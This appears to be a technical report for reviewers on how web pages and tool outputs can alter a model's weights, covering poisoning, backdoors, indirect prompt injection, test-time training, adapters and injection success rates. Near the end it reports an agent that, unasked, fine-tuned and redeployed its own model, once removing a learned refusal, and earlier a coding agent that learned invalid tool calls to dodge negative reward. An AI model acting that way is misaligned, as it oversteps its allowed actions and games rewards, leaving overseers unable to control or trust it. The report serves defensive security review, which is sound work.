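# Security risks of updating model weights from web pages and tool outputs

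## How text from the web can change a model's weights

A self-adapting retrieval system fetches text from outside sources and uses it to change its own weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds to any input. Most assistants that search the web read a page and answer without changing their weights. If a system also trains on the page, the page may influence its later answers, including answers to people who never saw it.

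Outside text means web pages, documents and tool outputs (the results that a search engine, database or program returns to the model) whose writers neither the operator nor the user has vetted. Training on this text is a security risk because anyone who can edit a page that the system will fetch can, in principle, change the model's weights slightly. The size of the change depends on how the update is designed.

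### One page, two routes

Suppose a local history site gives the wrong opening year for a bridge, and a user asks an assistant when the bridge opened. The assistant runs a search. This step, retrieval, finds relevant text in an outside source and gives it to the model. In the usual arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the text joins the user's question in the model's input. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that RAG lets an operator change a system's knowledge without retraining the model.

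The context window is the text a model reads while producing one answer. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. With the history page in the context window, the wrong year becomes a likely continuation, and the model may well give it to the user. The weights don't change, because prompting alters only the context and the network's momentary activations, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*. The system drops the page after the answer, so when the next person asks without fetching it, the model computes the same probabilities as it did before the page was read.

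Some assistants save notes from one session and read them back in later ones. The wrong year can persist in these notes for months, but they are still text in a context window, and deleting the note removes the error.

When a model is trained on a web page, the system feeds in the page's words, compares the model's prediction at each position with the actual token, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable next time. Jurafsky and Martin call this self-supervised training because the text itself provides the correct answers, so nobody has to add labels. With outside text, whoever wrote the page therefore chose the answers the model is trained to predict. The procedure doesn't check the page's claims, such as the bridge's opening year, against anything else.

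The line between the routes is less sharp mathematically. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that one can rewrite the effect of a context, token by token, as a series of gradient-style changes to the weights of one block of the network, for any prompt and any starting weights. But the formula for each change contains the query, so a different query gives different changes, and the system never saves any of them. A reviewer can use a cruder test by checking whether the weights file has changed afterwards.

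### What a training pass does

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which are numbers learned from more than 15 trillion tokens of text (Jurafsky and Martin). Training adjusts the weights to reduce a single score, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the text. For one token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks.

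The gradient, ∇L, gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. A gradient step moves every weight the other way:

θ′ = θ − η∇L

Here θ is all the weights before the step, and θ′ is the weights after it. The operator chooses the learning rate η, a small number that sets the size of the step.

A toy example reduces the model to one number, the logit, which is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The false claim about the bridge starts with a probability p of 0.01, which corresponds to a logit of −4.6. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) sets out the standard result that, for the token that the page contains, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is p − 1. With a learning rate of η = 0.5, each training pass therefore adds 0.5·(1 − p) to the logit.

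| Training passes on the page | Logit | Probability of the false claim | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 1 | −4.10 | 0.016 | 4.12 |
| 5 | −2.18 | 0.10 | 2.28 |
| 10 | −0.24 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 1.47 | 0.81 | 0.21 |

The push on the logit is strongest at the start, when 1 − p is nearly 1, but the probability rises slowly at first. The first pass adds about 0.6 of a percentage point, and the tenth adds nearly 8. A check after one pass would show almost no change, so it would not reveal the risk if the system is going to fetch the same page, or copies of it, every week.

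Resetting the weights returns the logit to −4.6 and the probability to 0.01, however many passes came before. Without a reset, the probability is 0.44 for everyone who asks after the tenth pass. A page in the context window might instead raise the probability to 0.9 for one answer and leave it at 0.01 for the next. The 0.9 is invented, like the other figures in this toy example.

The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* works through one training step for a small classifier that counts words to label reviews as positive or negative. Its weights start at zero, and the learning rate η is 0.1. The only training example is a favourable review with three positive words and two negative ones. After the step, the weight on positive words is 0.15 and a constant term has risen to 0.05. The weight on negative words has also risen, to 0.10, only because the review contained some. These numbers can't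 be used to predict what a real model would do. Real learning rates are usually far smaller, a real step changes a huge number of weights together, and other training text may push them the other way. The example also doesn't show that different inputs share the same weights.

In the same example, a new review containing only two negative words now gets a 0.56 probability of being positive, up from 0.50. More training examples would normally correct this, but one text has changed the prediction for an unrelated one. Language models share weights on a much larger scale. *From Projection to Prediction* gives gradient formulas in which each position in the text produces a correction to the output weights of every token in the vocabulary, and the correction then passes back to the layers below.

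### Updates that stay and updates that expire

A weight update is any change to a model's weights, whether from gradient steps or from adding weights that another network generated. The most common kind is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on additional data. Fine-tuning may adjust all the weights, some of them, or only extra parts that the operator attaches to the model. One such part is an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The best-known adapter design is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An operator can store, swap or remove an adapter.

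*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "continual fine-tuning" in its glossary for fine-tuning the same model repeatedly, each time starting from the previous version. A bad web page used in a March update can therefore still affect the June version.

Weight changes from test-time training are usually much shorter-lived. The system updates the weights on material related to the current query, answers, and in most designs discards the update. In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, Hardt and Sun (2024) retrieved texts similar to each test input from a fixed research corpus, trained the model on them briefly, and then restored the original weights. They did this partly to save computation, since the computation needed to read many retrieved texts in one context window grows with the square of their length. They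 restored the weights for a reason unrelated to security: they thought letting changes accumulate would make sense only if each input resembled the previous one. An operator whose users ask series of related questions could reasonably conclude that this condition holds and skip the reset.

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) examines a chat setting in which updates made on earlier queries persist between turns of a conversation. The training text comes from the user's own messages, so any conclusion about web pages is an inference from a related setting.

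### What an attacker controls

Security researchers classify attacks partly by what the attacker can change. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish resource control, the ability to modify pages or documents that a model will process while running, from training data control, the ability to insert or modify training samples.

An attacker with resource control can carry out indirect prompt injection by planting instructions in outside text, which the model may follow as if its user had given them. This is possible because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. An attacker with training data control can carry out data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change what the trained model does. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* also lists prompt injection, data poisoning and "knowledge poisoning"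 as separate attacks.

Anyone who can edit a page that a self-adapting retrieval system will fetch and train on has both resource control and training data control, even without access to the operator's datasets.

The same sentence can have different effects in the context window and in training data. An instruction in the context window causes harm when the model follows it. As training text, the same instruction makes the model more likely to produce similar text, which may or may not change what the model does when someone asks it for help. The bridge page contains no instruction, so it would pass a filter that looks only for injected commands, and the model would still learn from it in training.

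Environment poisoning connects the routes by which web text can change a model's weights. An attacker plants instructions where an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) collects training data. The agent follows the instructions, the system records the misbehaviour, and a later training run uses the record as an example to imitate.

Poisoning can also be hidden in a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain word or topic. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how attackers can mix their own material into the instruction data that organisations collect from crowdworkers and open-source contributors, because so much material is difficult to vet. Pages fetched automatically from the open web are also difficult to vet, probably more so, because there may be no contributor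 to ask. Some poisoning attacks need no trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) includes attacks that leave the user's input unchanged. The bridge page would be one of these, since anyone who asks the ordinary question could get the wrong year.

### Four questions for a reviewer

However a web page changes a model's weights, a reviewer has to find out how strong the change's effect is, whom it affects, how long it lasts, and whether anyone can trace it and remove it.

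Studies usually report strength as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Each study sets its own definition of success, so rates from different studies can seldom be compared directly. Fendley and colleagues also measure efficiency, which relates an attack's effect to the amount of data the attacker must poison. Neither measure by itself puts the two routes on one scale. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) proposes measuring both context and weights by the bits they save the model when it predicts answers to held-out queries. The average saving equals the information stored about the query, plus a correction to the model's general expectations about outputs, minus what the model loses by using the stored material imperfectly. Even a text that contains nothing about the query can supply the correction, so an irrelevant page can still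 shift an answer.

In the toy example, ten passes lower the surprisal (negative log probability) of the false claim from 6.6 bits to 1.2 and raise that of the true answer from about 0.01 bits to 0.84. The false claim then has a probability of 0.44, and a page in the context window that produced the same probability would give the claim the same surprisal.

When a model reads a malicious page in its context, the page can affect the sessions that fetch it and anyone affected by what an agent does in those sessions. When the page is used for training, it can affect everyone whose answers come from the updated weights, which could be one customer with a private adapter or all users of a shared model. A backdoor makes it hard to see how many people are affected. Fendley and colleagues define clean performance as how closely a poisoned model matches the original on unpoisoned inputs. An attacker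 wants a close match, so a good average score on ordinary questions is weak evidence that an update is harmless.

How long an effect lasts can be measured partly by the time until the answer ends, someone deletes the note, or someone restores the earlier weights. For updates that stay, Fendley and colleagues instead use persistence, which is how well the attack survives new conditions such as more fine-tuning on clean data, a defence, or a change of task. A poisoned update could remain in a model for a year only because nobody trained the model further, then disappear the first time it is fine-tuned on clean data, while another could survive several such runs.

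None of the six metrics in that review measures whether an operator can identify the page responsible and undo its effect. On the context route, this is mostly a matter of finding the page in the logs and blocking it or deleting it from the index, though that can't undo an email an agent has already sent. Effects on weights are harder to trace and remove because the gradient for each weight is a sum over every position in every text in the batch, and the finished weight holds only the total. To trace a behaviour to its source, the operator therefore needs data provenance, a record of where each text came from and how the system processed it, and has to start keeping it before the update.

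Removing the influence of unwanted data from a model is called machine unlearning. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish exact methods, which retrain from scratch or from a saved checkpoint, from approximate methods, which adjust the existing weights to cancel that influence. Exact methods give stronger guarantees but require more computation. The toy example shows why cancelling is only approximate. Its first pass added 0.495 to the logit. Subtracting 0.495 after the tenth pass lowers the probability from 0.44 to 0.33, but a model that had made only nine passes would be at 0.37. The results differ because the first pass changed the weights that the later steps started from, which slightly changed the size of each step.

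## Finding where retrieved text enters training

To trace a behaviour back to a page, an operator has to know every place where a page can change the weights. Existing guidance on model risk offers little help because, as Nagaraj points out in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, it assumes that an organisation develops a model, validates it and then uses it unchanged. That assumption fails for a system that updates its own weights in production, because a validation report covers only the version that was tested.

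### Working backwards from the weights

A company may fetch outside text in dozens of places, and most of them probably feed only a context window. Far fewer processes can change the weights, so it is quicker to start the inventory there:

1. List every process that can write to the storage or memory from which the server loads its weights, including adapters.
2. For each process, find the text that goes into the update and work out who could have written it.
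3. Record what part that text plays in the update.
4. Record what ends the update, and whose answers use the changed weights until then.

The third step takes the most care because outside text can play four roles in training. It can be a training target, the tokens that the update makes more probable. It can be a condition, which the model reads while learning to predict a target from somewhere else. It can be source material, from which a model writes the targets or another network computes new weights. It can also influence a reward, the score that determines which of the model's own outputs training reinforces. An author whose text is the target chooses the exact words the model learns. The other roles give an author less control over the wording, but the effect may be just as strong.

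### Updates for a single query

In Hardt and Sun's system, all of the retrieved text was the training target. For each test input, the system found up to 50 similar texts (its nearest neighbours) in an index of 210 million sequences. It took one gradient step on each text with the ordinary next-token loss, starting with the most similar.

The length of the author's text also affected the number of training steps. When a text was too long for the model to read at once, the system split it into chunks and took one step per chunk, so a book could change the weights many times and a short note only once. The similarity search used only the opening of a long text, but the system trained on all of it. A reviewer checking why the system picked a document could therefore be looking at a different part from the one that accounted for most of the training. Hardt and Sun did not test attacks, so these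 risks are inferred from the system's design.

Training on 50 neighbours cut the number of bits a small GPT-2 model needed to predict each byte of text by about 20%, and most of the improvement came from the first 20 neighbours. On code, the reduction was more than 60%. Training reduced a larger GPT-2's bits per byte from 1.07 to 0.85, while putting the neighbours in the context window reduced them only to 1.06. This comparison overstates the advantage of training, since GPT-2 reads only about a thousand tokens at a time and had not been trained to use retrieved text. GPT-Neo, which had already been trained on the corpus used to build the index, improved by only about 4%.

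Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Retrieval! Test Time Adaptation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, applied the idea to questions that people would normally answer by searching the web. Their system, TTARAG, first restores the model's original weights. It then retrieves passages for the query, drops very short ones, and splits each remaining passage at its first punctuation mark, or in the middle if no punctuation mark gives a usable split. The model learns to predict the ending of each passage from the beginning and the query:

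L = −Σ log P(endingᵢ | beginningᵢ, q; θ)

Here q is the query, θ is the weights, and the sum runs over the passages. In the main experiments, the system trained on only three passages per query.

Suppose the local history page gives the wrong year in the sentence "After two years of work, the bridge opened in 1931". TTARAG would split the sentence at the comma, making the first half part of the condition and the second half, with the wrong year, the target. Because the condition also includes the user's question, the update would train the model to give the wrong year in response to that question. The passages are still in the context window when the system answers, so the page influences the answer through both the updated weights and the context.

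A reviewer needs to know when a system restores its weights. Hardt and Sun restored them after each test input, whereas TTARAG restores them before the next round of training. If a later query skips training, perhaps because the search returned nothing long enough, it might run on weights changed by pages retrieved for someone else's query. An operator can prevent this by also restoring the weights after every answer.

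TTARAG is the closest of these designs to the central case, a system that trains on web pages. Its test set, CRAG, has 2,706 questions, each with up to 50 pages from a web search service. Training raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on these questions from 29.8% to 31.9%. The same model reached 31.6% with unchanged weights when prompted to reason step by step. On two other small models, training scored 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points higher than that prompt. Training also took less time per question (about 2.5 seconds, compared with 4.3).

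Accuracy rose much more on medical questions, from 55.6% to 75.0% on BioASQ, a set written by biomedical experts, and from 46.6% to 57.4% on PubMedQA. For these questions, the system retrieved biomedical articles and abstracts rather than pages from the open web. On this evidence, the case for training is weakest for open-web text, which is also the least trustworthy.

### Training text that the model writes

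Training on a passage once may teach a model very little of the passage's content. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on single passages from the question-answering dataset SQuAD, then asked it questions about each passage without showing it the text. Accuracy rose from 32.7% before training to 33.5% after.

Their own system, SEAL, has the model rewrite the passage before training on it. The model reads a passage C and writes a self-edit, SE, which is a list of inferences, consequences and restatements. The system fine-tunes an adapter on that list with the ordinary next-token loss and then asks the updated model questions about the passage:

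SE ∼ LM_θ(· | C),  θ′ = SFT(θ, SE),  r = score of θ′ on questions about C

LM_θ is the model before the update, SFT is the fine-tuning step, and r is the reward. An outer loop uses the rewards to train the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, it samples five self-edits and keeps the one that helped most, then fine-tunes the model to write others like those it kept. After two rounds, accuracy without the passage reached 47.0%, just above the 46.3% that Zweiger and colleagues got by training on text written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

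SEAL kept most of this gain when it trained on 200 passages together, reaching 43.8%. But the model could already understand these passages when they were in its context window, so the gain is a reason to accept the risk only if an operator wants the model to work without the text.

An outsider who writes the passage supplies source material, and the model chooses the wording of the training targets. A wrong opening year in the passage could appear in several of the model's statements. Tests of lasting updates are needed to determine whether rewriting spreads a planted claim or weakens it.

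In these experiments, whoever wrote a passage had no control over the reward, because the questions and correct answers came with the dataset. Most web pages don't come with questions, but Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own while the passage is still in its context. If an operator did this with web pages, the same false claim could shape both the training text and the test of whether training had worked, and a model that had learned the wrong year would then be marked correct.

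In another experiment, on visual puzzles, the self-edit specified the learning rate and the number of training passes. These self-edits worked on 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before the reinforcement learning. The experiment used only a few puzzles, chosen because a small model could solve them. If an operator let a model choose these settings after reading outside text, the text could affect the size of the update as well as its content. A reviewer should therefore check whether the training settings are fixed.

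### One adapter per document

Parametric RAG does its training before anyone asks a question. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the design, which Su and colleagues introduced, and test it again. For each document, the model writes several paraphrases and a set of questions with answers. The system joins document, question and answer into training examples z and fits a small adapter Δθᵢ to them, leaving the base weights θ alone:

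minimise −Σ log P(z | θ + Δθᵢ)

A document's outside author writes some of its adapter's training targets directly, because the document is part of every example, and supplies the source material for the rest. When a query arrives, the system retrieves the best-matching documents, adds their adapters together, and answers with θ + Δθ₁ + … + Δθₖ. A poisoned document can affect a query only if the system retrieves it, but its adapter then changes the weights used for the whole answer, including the parts that rely on other documents.

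Earlier work had found parametric RAG more accurate than ordinary retrieval. Tang and colleagues attribute part of that lead to the scoring, which penalised long answers. In one of their examples, a correct but detailed answer scored 0.33 and a terse one scored 1.0. When they counted an answer as right if it contained the correct information, parametric RAG alone did not consistently beat ordinary retrieval, but combining adapters with text in the context window did best. Adapters also made the model more faithful to documents that contradicted what it had learned earlier. This is useful when the document is correct, but one can infer that it could well do harm when the page is false.

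*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) produces the adapter without training on the document. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. The unmodified model reads the document c once. The hypernetwork H then takes the model's internal activations from each layer and outputs the adapter H(c) in a single forward pass, which is one run through the network with no gradient steps.

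The developers had previously trained the hypernetwork to minimise

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_{θ+H(c)}(y | x) )

where x is a question and y an answer. The expression measures how far two sets of answer probabilities differ. The first comes from the model with the document in its context window, and the second from the model with the adapter and no document. Training thus teaches the hypernetwork to produce adapters that imitate the effect of reading.

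All this happens in advance, on documents that the developers chose. When a web page arrives later, its author supplies c, and the system computes no loss or gradient. The page still changes the weights that produce the answer, but no training job appears in the logs, so an inventory that lists only training jobs would miss this change.

An adapter can evidently carry some of a request as well as facts. Charakorn and colleagues gave the question to the hypernetwork and showed the model only the passage. The model's replies were wordy, but they recovered 59% of the words in the correct answers, against 19% for a model without the context. Nobody planted an instruction in this experiment, but the result is a reason to include pages containing instructions in the inventory, alongside pages with factual claims.

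Doc-to-LoRA is attractive mainly for its speed and memory savings. On SQuAD, it reached 82.5% of the score that the same model got with the passage in its context window, but it absorbed a passage in less than a second, while gradient training took at least 40 seconds. A document of 128,000 tokens needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory in the context window and less than 50 megabytes as an adapter.

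*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) later used the method to generate adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, twenty times more than the largest model in earlier work of this kind. With an adapter, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of tokens in unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, compared with 63.4% without one. These figures measure next-token prediction, so they can't be compared with question-answering scores.

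The Internalizer also has a different training objective. Its hypernetwork learned from reference text instead of the model's own answers, because Devine and colleagues thought that imitating a weak model would limit what the adapter could hold. This could matter for security because, if the model's answers express doubt about a claim it has read, imitation includes that doubt in the training target, while reference text leaves it out. Whether this makes a practical difference for planted text is an open question.

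Storing an adapter for each document uses a lot of space if, for example, an assistant reads a constant stream of news articles. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines several documents into one adapter of fixed size. It averages the hypernetwork's intermediate codes for the documents, adds a learned correction, and converts the result into the adapter. This worked better for answering questions about sets of documents than merging finished adapters.

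Merging adapters makes a bad page's influence harder to remove. An operator can delete a separate adapter that came from a bad page, but has to rebuild a merged one from the remaining documents, which is only possible if the system has kept those documents or their codes. Until the operator does so, the bad page can affect every question that uses the merged adapter. Parametric RAG has a similar variant that encodes a whole collection into a few shared adapters.

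### Recorded sessions and votes

An agent's session record contains what it read and what it did. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vSFT*, trained a hypernetwork on records of successful sessions, with a loss that covered only the agent's actions:

L = −mean of log P(aₛ | x, o₁…oₛ, a₁…aₛ₋₁)

Here x is the task, aₛ is the action at step s, and the o's are the observations the agent has received so far. A web page or tool output would be one of these observations, so the model would be conditioned on its text but not trained to predict it. The page's author therefore can't use this loss to make the model repeat the page. But if the page changed what the agent did, the model is trained to predict the changed action, and environment poisoning exploits this.

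Keeping only successful sessions may not help much. An agent could finish the user's task and also follow a planted instruction, and a test that checks only the task would pass the session. Reviewers should also check that the training code excludes observations from the loss, since a mistake there would turn every page the agent read into a training target.

Once the hypernetwork is ready, vSFT uses it while the agent works. After a failed attempt, a supervisor model reads the session and writes feedback. The hypernetwork turns this feedback, together with the agent's standing instructions and examples, into an adapter that replaces the previous one for the next attempt. A page that the agent read during the failed attempt could therefore reach the weights through the supervisor's feedback. Wen and colleagues also merged these temporary adapters into a lasting one that helped with new tasks.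 On WebShop, a simulated online shop, their agent's success rate was 4.8 points higher than with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and 18.2 points higher than with Reflexion, which keeps its written feedback in the context window. The agents worked in simulations and read no pages by unknown authors.

Test-time reinforcement learning with majority-vote rewards needs neither a supervisor nor known correct answers. The model answers the same question several times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct, giving a reward of 1 to attempts that match it and 0 to the rest. According to Zweiger and colleagues, methods that use majority votes or the model's own confidence as rewards have improved performance in mathematics, but the model's current ability to evaluate answers limits how much they can improve it.

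A maths problem needs no retrieved pages, but if a retrieval system fetched pages before the vote, whoever wrote them could influence the reward. Suppose the model makes five independent attempts at the bridge question, each giving either the right year or the same wrong one. If each attempt has a 0.4 chance of being wrong, the wrong year wins the vote 32% of the time. If a page in the context window raises that chance to 0.6, the wrong year wins 68% of the time, and the update makes the model more likely to give that year in the next vote. These figures are invented, and the risk is an inference from how the reward works.

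### Products that retrain on live use

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described two products that learn from their users' behaviour. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The post had appeared by October 2025, when RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* discussed it. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update.

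In a simplified form of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

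Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the new version before releasing it. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

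Neither post mentions training on retrieved web pages. They describe a narrower way for outsiders to affect the weights. Users influence the reward by accepting or rejecting the model's output, or by complaining about it. Composer also reads files and runs commands, so text from a third-party software library could be in its context when it chooses an action. It is not documented whether such text has ever influenced an update.

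The Composer post also shows why an inventory should include the rules for discarding data. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting the invalid calls as bad examples.

Less information is public about newer versions. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 started from the open-weights model Kimi 2.5 and was trained in a simulated coding environment, but lists its other training data as undisclosed. Beyond Cursor, Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups built around systems that improve after release. That count includes systems that only save notes or revise their own instructions, so the number that change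 weights is smaller by an unknown amount.

TTARAG, the clearest case of training on pages from a web search, is a research system. None of the developer accounts cited here describes a commercial product that does the same. This is weak evidence that no such product exists, because vendors don't have to publish how they train their models. A buyer should ask the vendor for a written answer.

### Agents that retrain a model unasked

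Some paths to the weights may not appear in any design document. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a report by the security company Irregular dated 16 September 2026, describes an agent that retrained its own model without being instructed to. This happened in controlled experiments, not in an incident at a customer.

Irregular ran two copies of one open-weights model, one as a coding agent and the other in an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language. The application initially scored 0% on test queries. Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instructions did not mention training, but the agent had access to the application's code, the weights, the training tools and the means of deploying a new version. The agent identified the model as the problem,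 fine-tuned it, and replaced the version that served both the application and future copies of the agent.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's code. They often failed to finish the update. In other tests, such updates caused the model to absorb sensitive information and repeat it later, and removed a learned refusal.

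The experiment shows that an agent can choose training data and deploy the resulting model during ordinary maintenance. It did not involve planted web pages, but we can infer that if such an agent also browses the web, a page it reads could end up in that data. The inventory should therefore include every agent that has access to training tools and can replace the weights in use, whatever its official task.

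### How long each update lasts and whom it reaches

The method alone doesn't determine how long an update lasts. An operator could keep a SEAL adapter for one customer or merge it into the weights that everyone uses, and has the same choice with updates trained on majority-vote rewards. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would confine an update to one customer. For each process in the inventory, the reviewer should record where the operator stores the result. The table gives the usual cases.

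| Lifetime | Designs | What ends the update | Who can get an affected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer or one attempt at a task | Training on retrieved neighbours; TTARAG; vSFT's temporary adapters | The system restores the original weights or loads the next adapter | The user whose query or task triggered the update, and later users if the reset fails |
| One document's adapter | Parametric RAG; Doc-to-LoRA; Internalizer | The operator deletes the adapter | Anyone whose question causes the system to load that adapter |
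| A merged adapter for several documents | Latent Merger; the shared-adapter variant of parametric RAG | The operator rebuilds the adapter without the bad document | Anyone whose question uses the merged adapter, even if it concerns another document |
| One user or organisation | SEAL or lasting vSFT adapters, if the operator stores them separately for each customer | The operator deletes the adapter or restores an earlier one | That customer, in all later sessions that use the adapter |
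| All users | Cursor's Tab and Composer; SEAL or majority-vote training on shared weights; the model that Irregular's agent replaced | The operator restores an earlier version of the weights | Everyone who uses the model, including other applications and agents that share it |

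## Measuring what the text can do without training

A system that trains on web pages usually also reads them when it answers. If the operator switches training off, the system still has the security problems of an ordinary search assistant. A reviewer should measure these problems first, because only the harm beyond them can be attributed to training.

### From a page to an affected session

A malicious page in the context window does harm only if three conditions hold. The system has to retrieve the page. The model then has to accept the page's false claim or follow its planted instruction. Finally, the system has to permit the result, such as an email that the agent tries to send. The expected number of affected sessions is

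N × r × m × a

where N is the number of queries, r is the share of queries that retrieve the page, m is the share of those readings in which the model accepts or obeys it, and a is the share of the resulting actions that the system permits.

Suppose an assistant answers 100,000 queries and retrieves a page with a planted instruction in 0.5% of them, so the model reads the page 500 times. If the model follows the instruction 2% of the time and nothing blocks the action, the page affects ten sessions. If the assistant asked users to confirm the action and they refused half the time, the page would affect five sessions. The count stops rising when someone takes the page down or the operator blocks the page. These rates are invented, and an operator should replace them with its own.

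A published attack success rate may cover one of these conditions or all three. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested an instruction placed at different points in an agent's five-turn task. With GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, attacks succeeded 60% of the time at the first turn and never at the fifth. The rate could fall because the model resisted or because the agent finished its work before reaching the instruction, so the paper counted these cases separately. A Claude Haiku agent was never compromised, partly because it used its tools more cautiously. An operator who made such an agent search more often would have to measure again.

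*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) divides 14,560 attack runs in a similar way. The attack succeeded fully in 5.6% of runs and partly in 2.0%. The model explicitly refused in 68.4%. In another 21.6%, the planted text reached the model but had no effect that met the success criteria. A second scoring method gave rates of 5.3% for full success and 7.3% for partial success, so the full-success rate is the safer figure to use.

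A refusal protects the user in that session, but the text may still enter training, because an update can include a page whether or not the model obeyed its instructions. In the worked example, all 490 readings that did no harm could supply training text.

### False claims

Much of the research on planted false claims builds on PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues described in 2024. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, explains that each PoisonedRAG passage had one part meant to influence the search ranking and another meant to influence the answer. The two parts correspond to r and m. The attacker could plant several passages for each question, which made the search more likely to return at least one.

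Newer attacks use a single page. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) compared five of them on eight models. One simply asserts the wrong answer, one supports it with invented citations, one presents it as a recent update, one words it like an instruction, and one rebuts the correct answer. The researchers took 100 questions from each of three standard question sets, keeping only questions the system had answered correctly before the attack. For each question, they planted one document and gave the model the top five search results.

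No attack worked best on every model. On GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, the fake update succeeded on 76%, 91% and 69% of questions in the three sets, and the rebuttal on 44%, 44% and 31%. On GPT-5.2, the instruction-like passage succeeded on 91% to 99%. The rebuttal did best on Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, where it succeeded on 86% to 94%. An operator who tested GPT-5.5 with only the rebuttal would have underestimated the risk by about half.

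These rates probably overstate how often the model was fooled, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any reply that contained the wrong answer as a success, even if the reply mentioned that answer only to reject it.

Even so, false claims can affect far more sessions than the ten in the worked example. If users asked the assistant the question that the page targets 500 times, a 76% success rate would mean 380 affected answers. This is hard to avoid, because a retrieval system is supposed to use a current page over what the model learned in training. The same behaviour that lets an assistant report yesterday's election result can also lead it to repeat the wrong opening year for the bridge from the local history page.

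Rates from small test collections are weaker evidence about retrieval. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 61% to 91% with one document per question on four small models. But for one of the question sets, the index held at most 127 genuine passages, compared with about 2.7 million in the full collection, so a planted page had very little competition for a place in the search results. On the open web, r would probably be lower, although an attacker can choose an obscure question that few pages answer.

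### Planted instructions

The best recent models resist planted instructions much better than false claims. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. The Decoder also reports that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rates were 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5.

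Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1, which it described at the start of September 2026 as its most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the document. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so a buyer shouldn't treat the injection results as a general measure of safety.

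The 2.0% figure is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded at least once in 15 attempts, so the worked example needs it converted to a rate per reading. If the attack succeeded on only one of the 15 attempts in each of those scenarios, the average rate per attempt would be 2.0% ÷ 15, or 0.13%, which is less than one affected session in 500 readings. If it succeeded on every attempt, the rate would be 2.0%, or ten sessions. The higher figure is more sensible for planning because a web page shows the same text to everyone, and an attacker can test many versions in private and publish the one that works.

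Zero successes in 129 scenarios also leave some room for risk. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, the highest success rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence would be about 2.3%, from (1 − p)¹²⁹ = 0.05. At that rate, about 11 of 500 readings would be successes. The scenarios were presumably harder than ordinary browsing, so the true rate could well be much lower.

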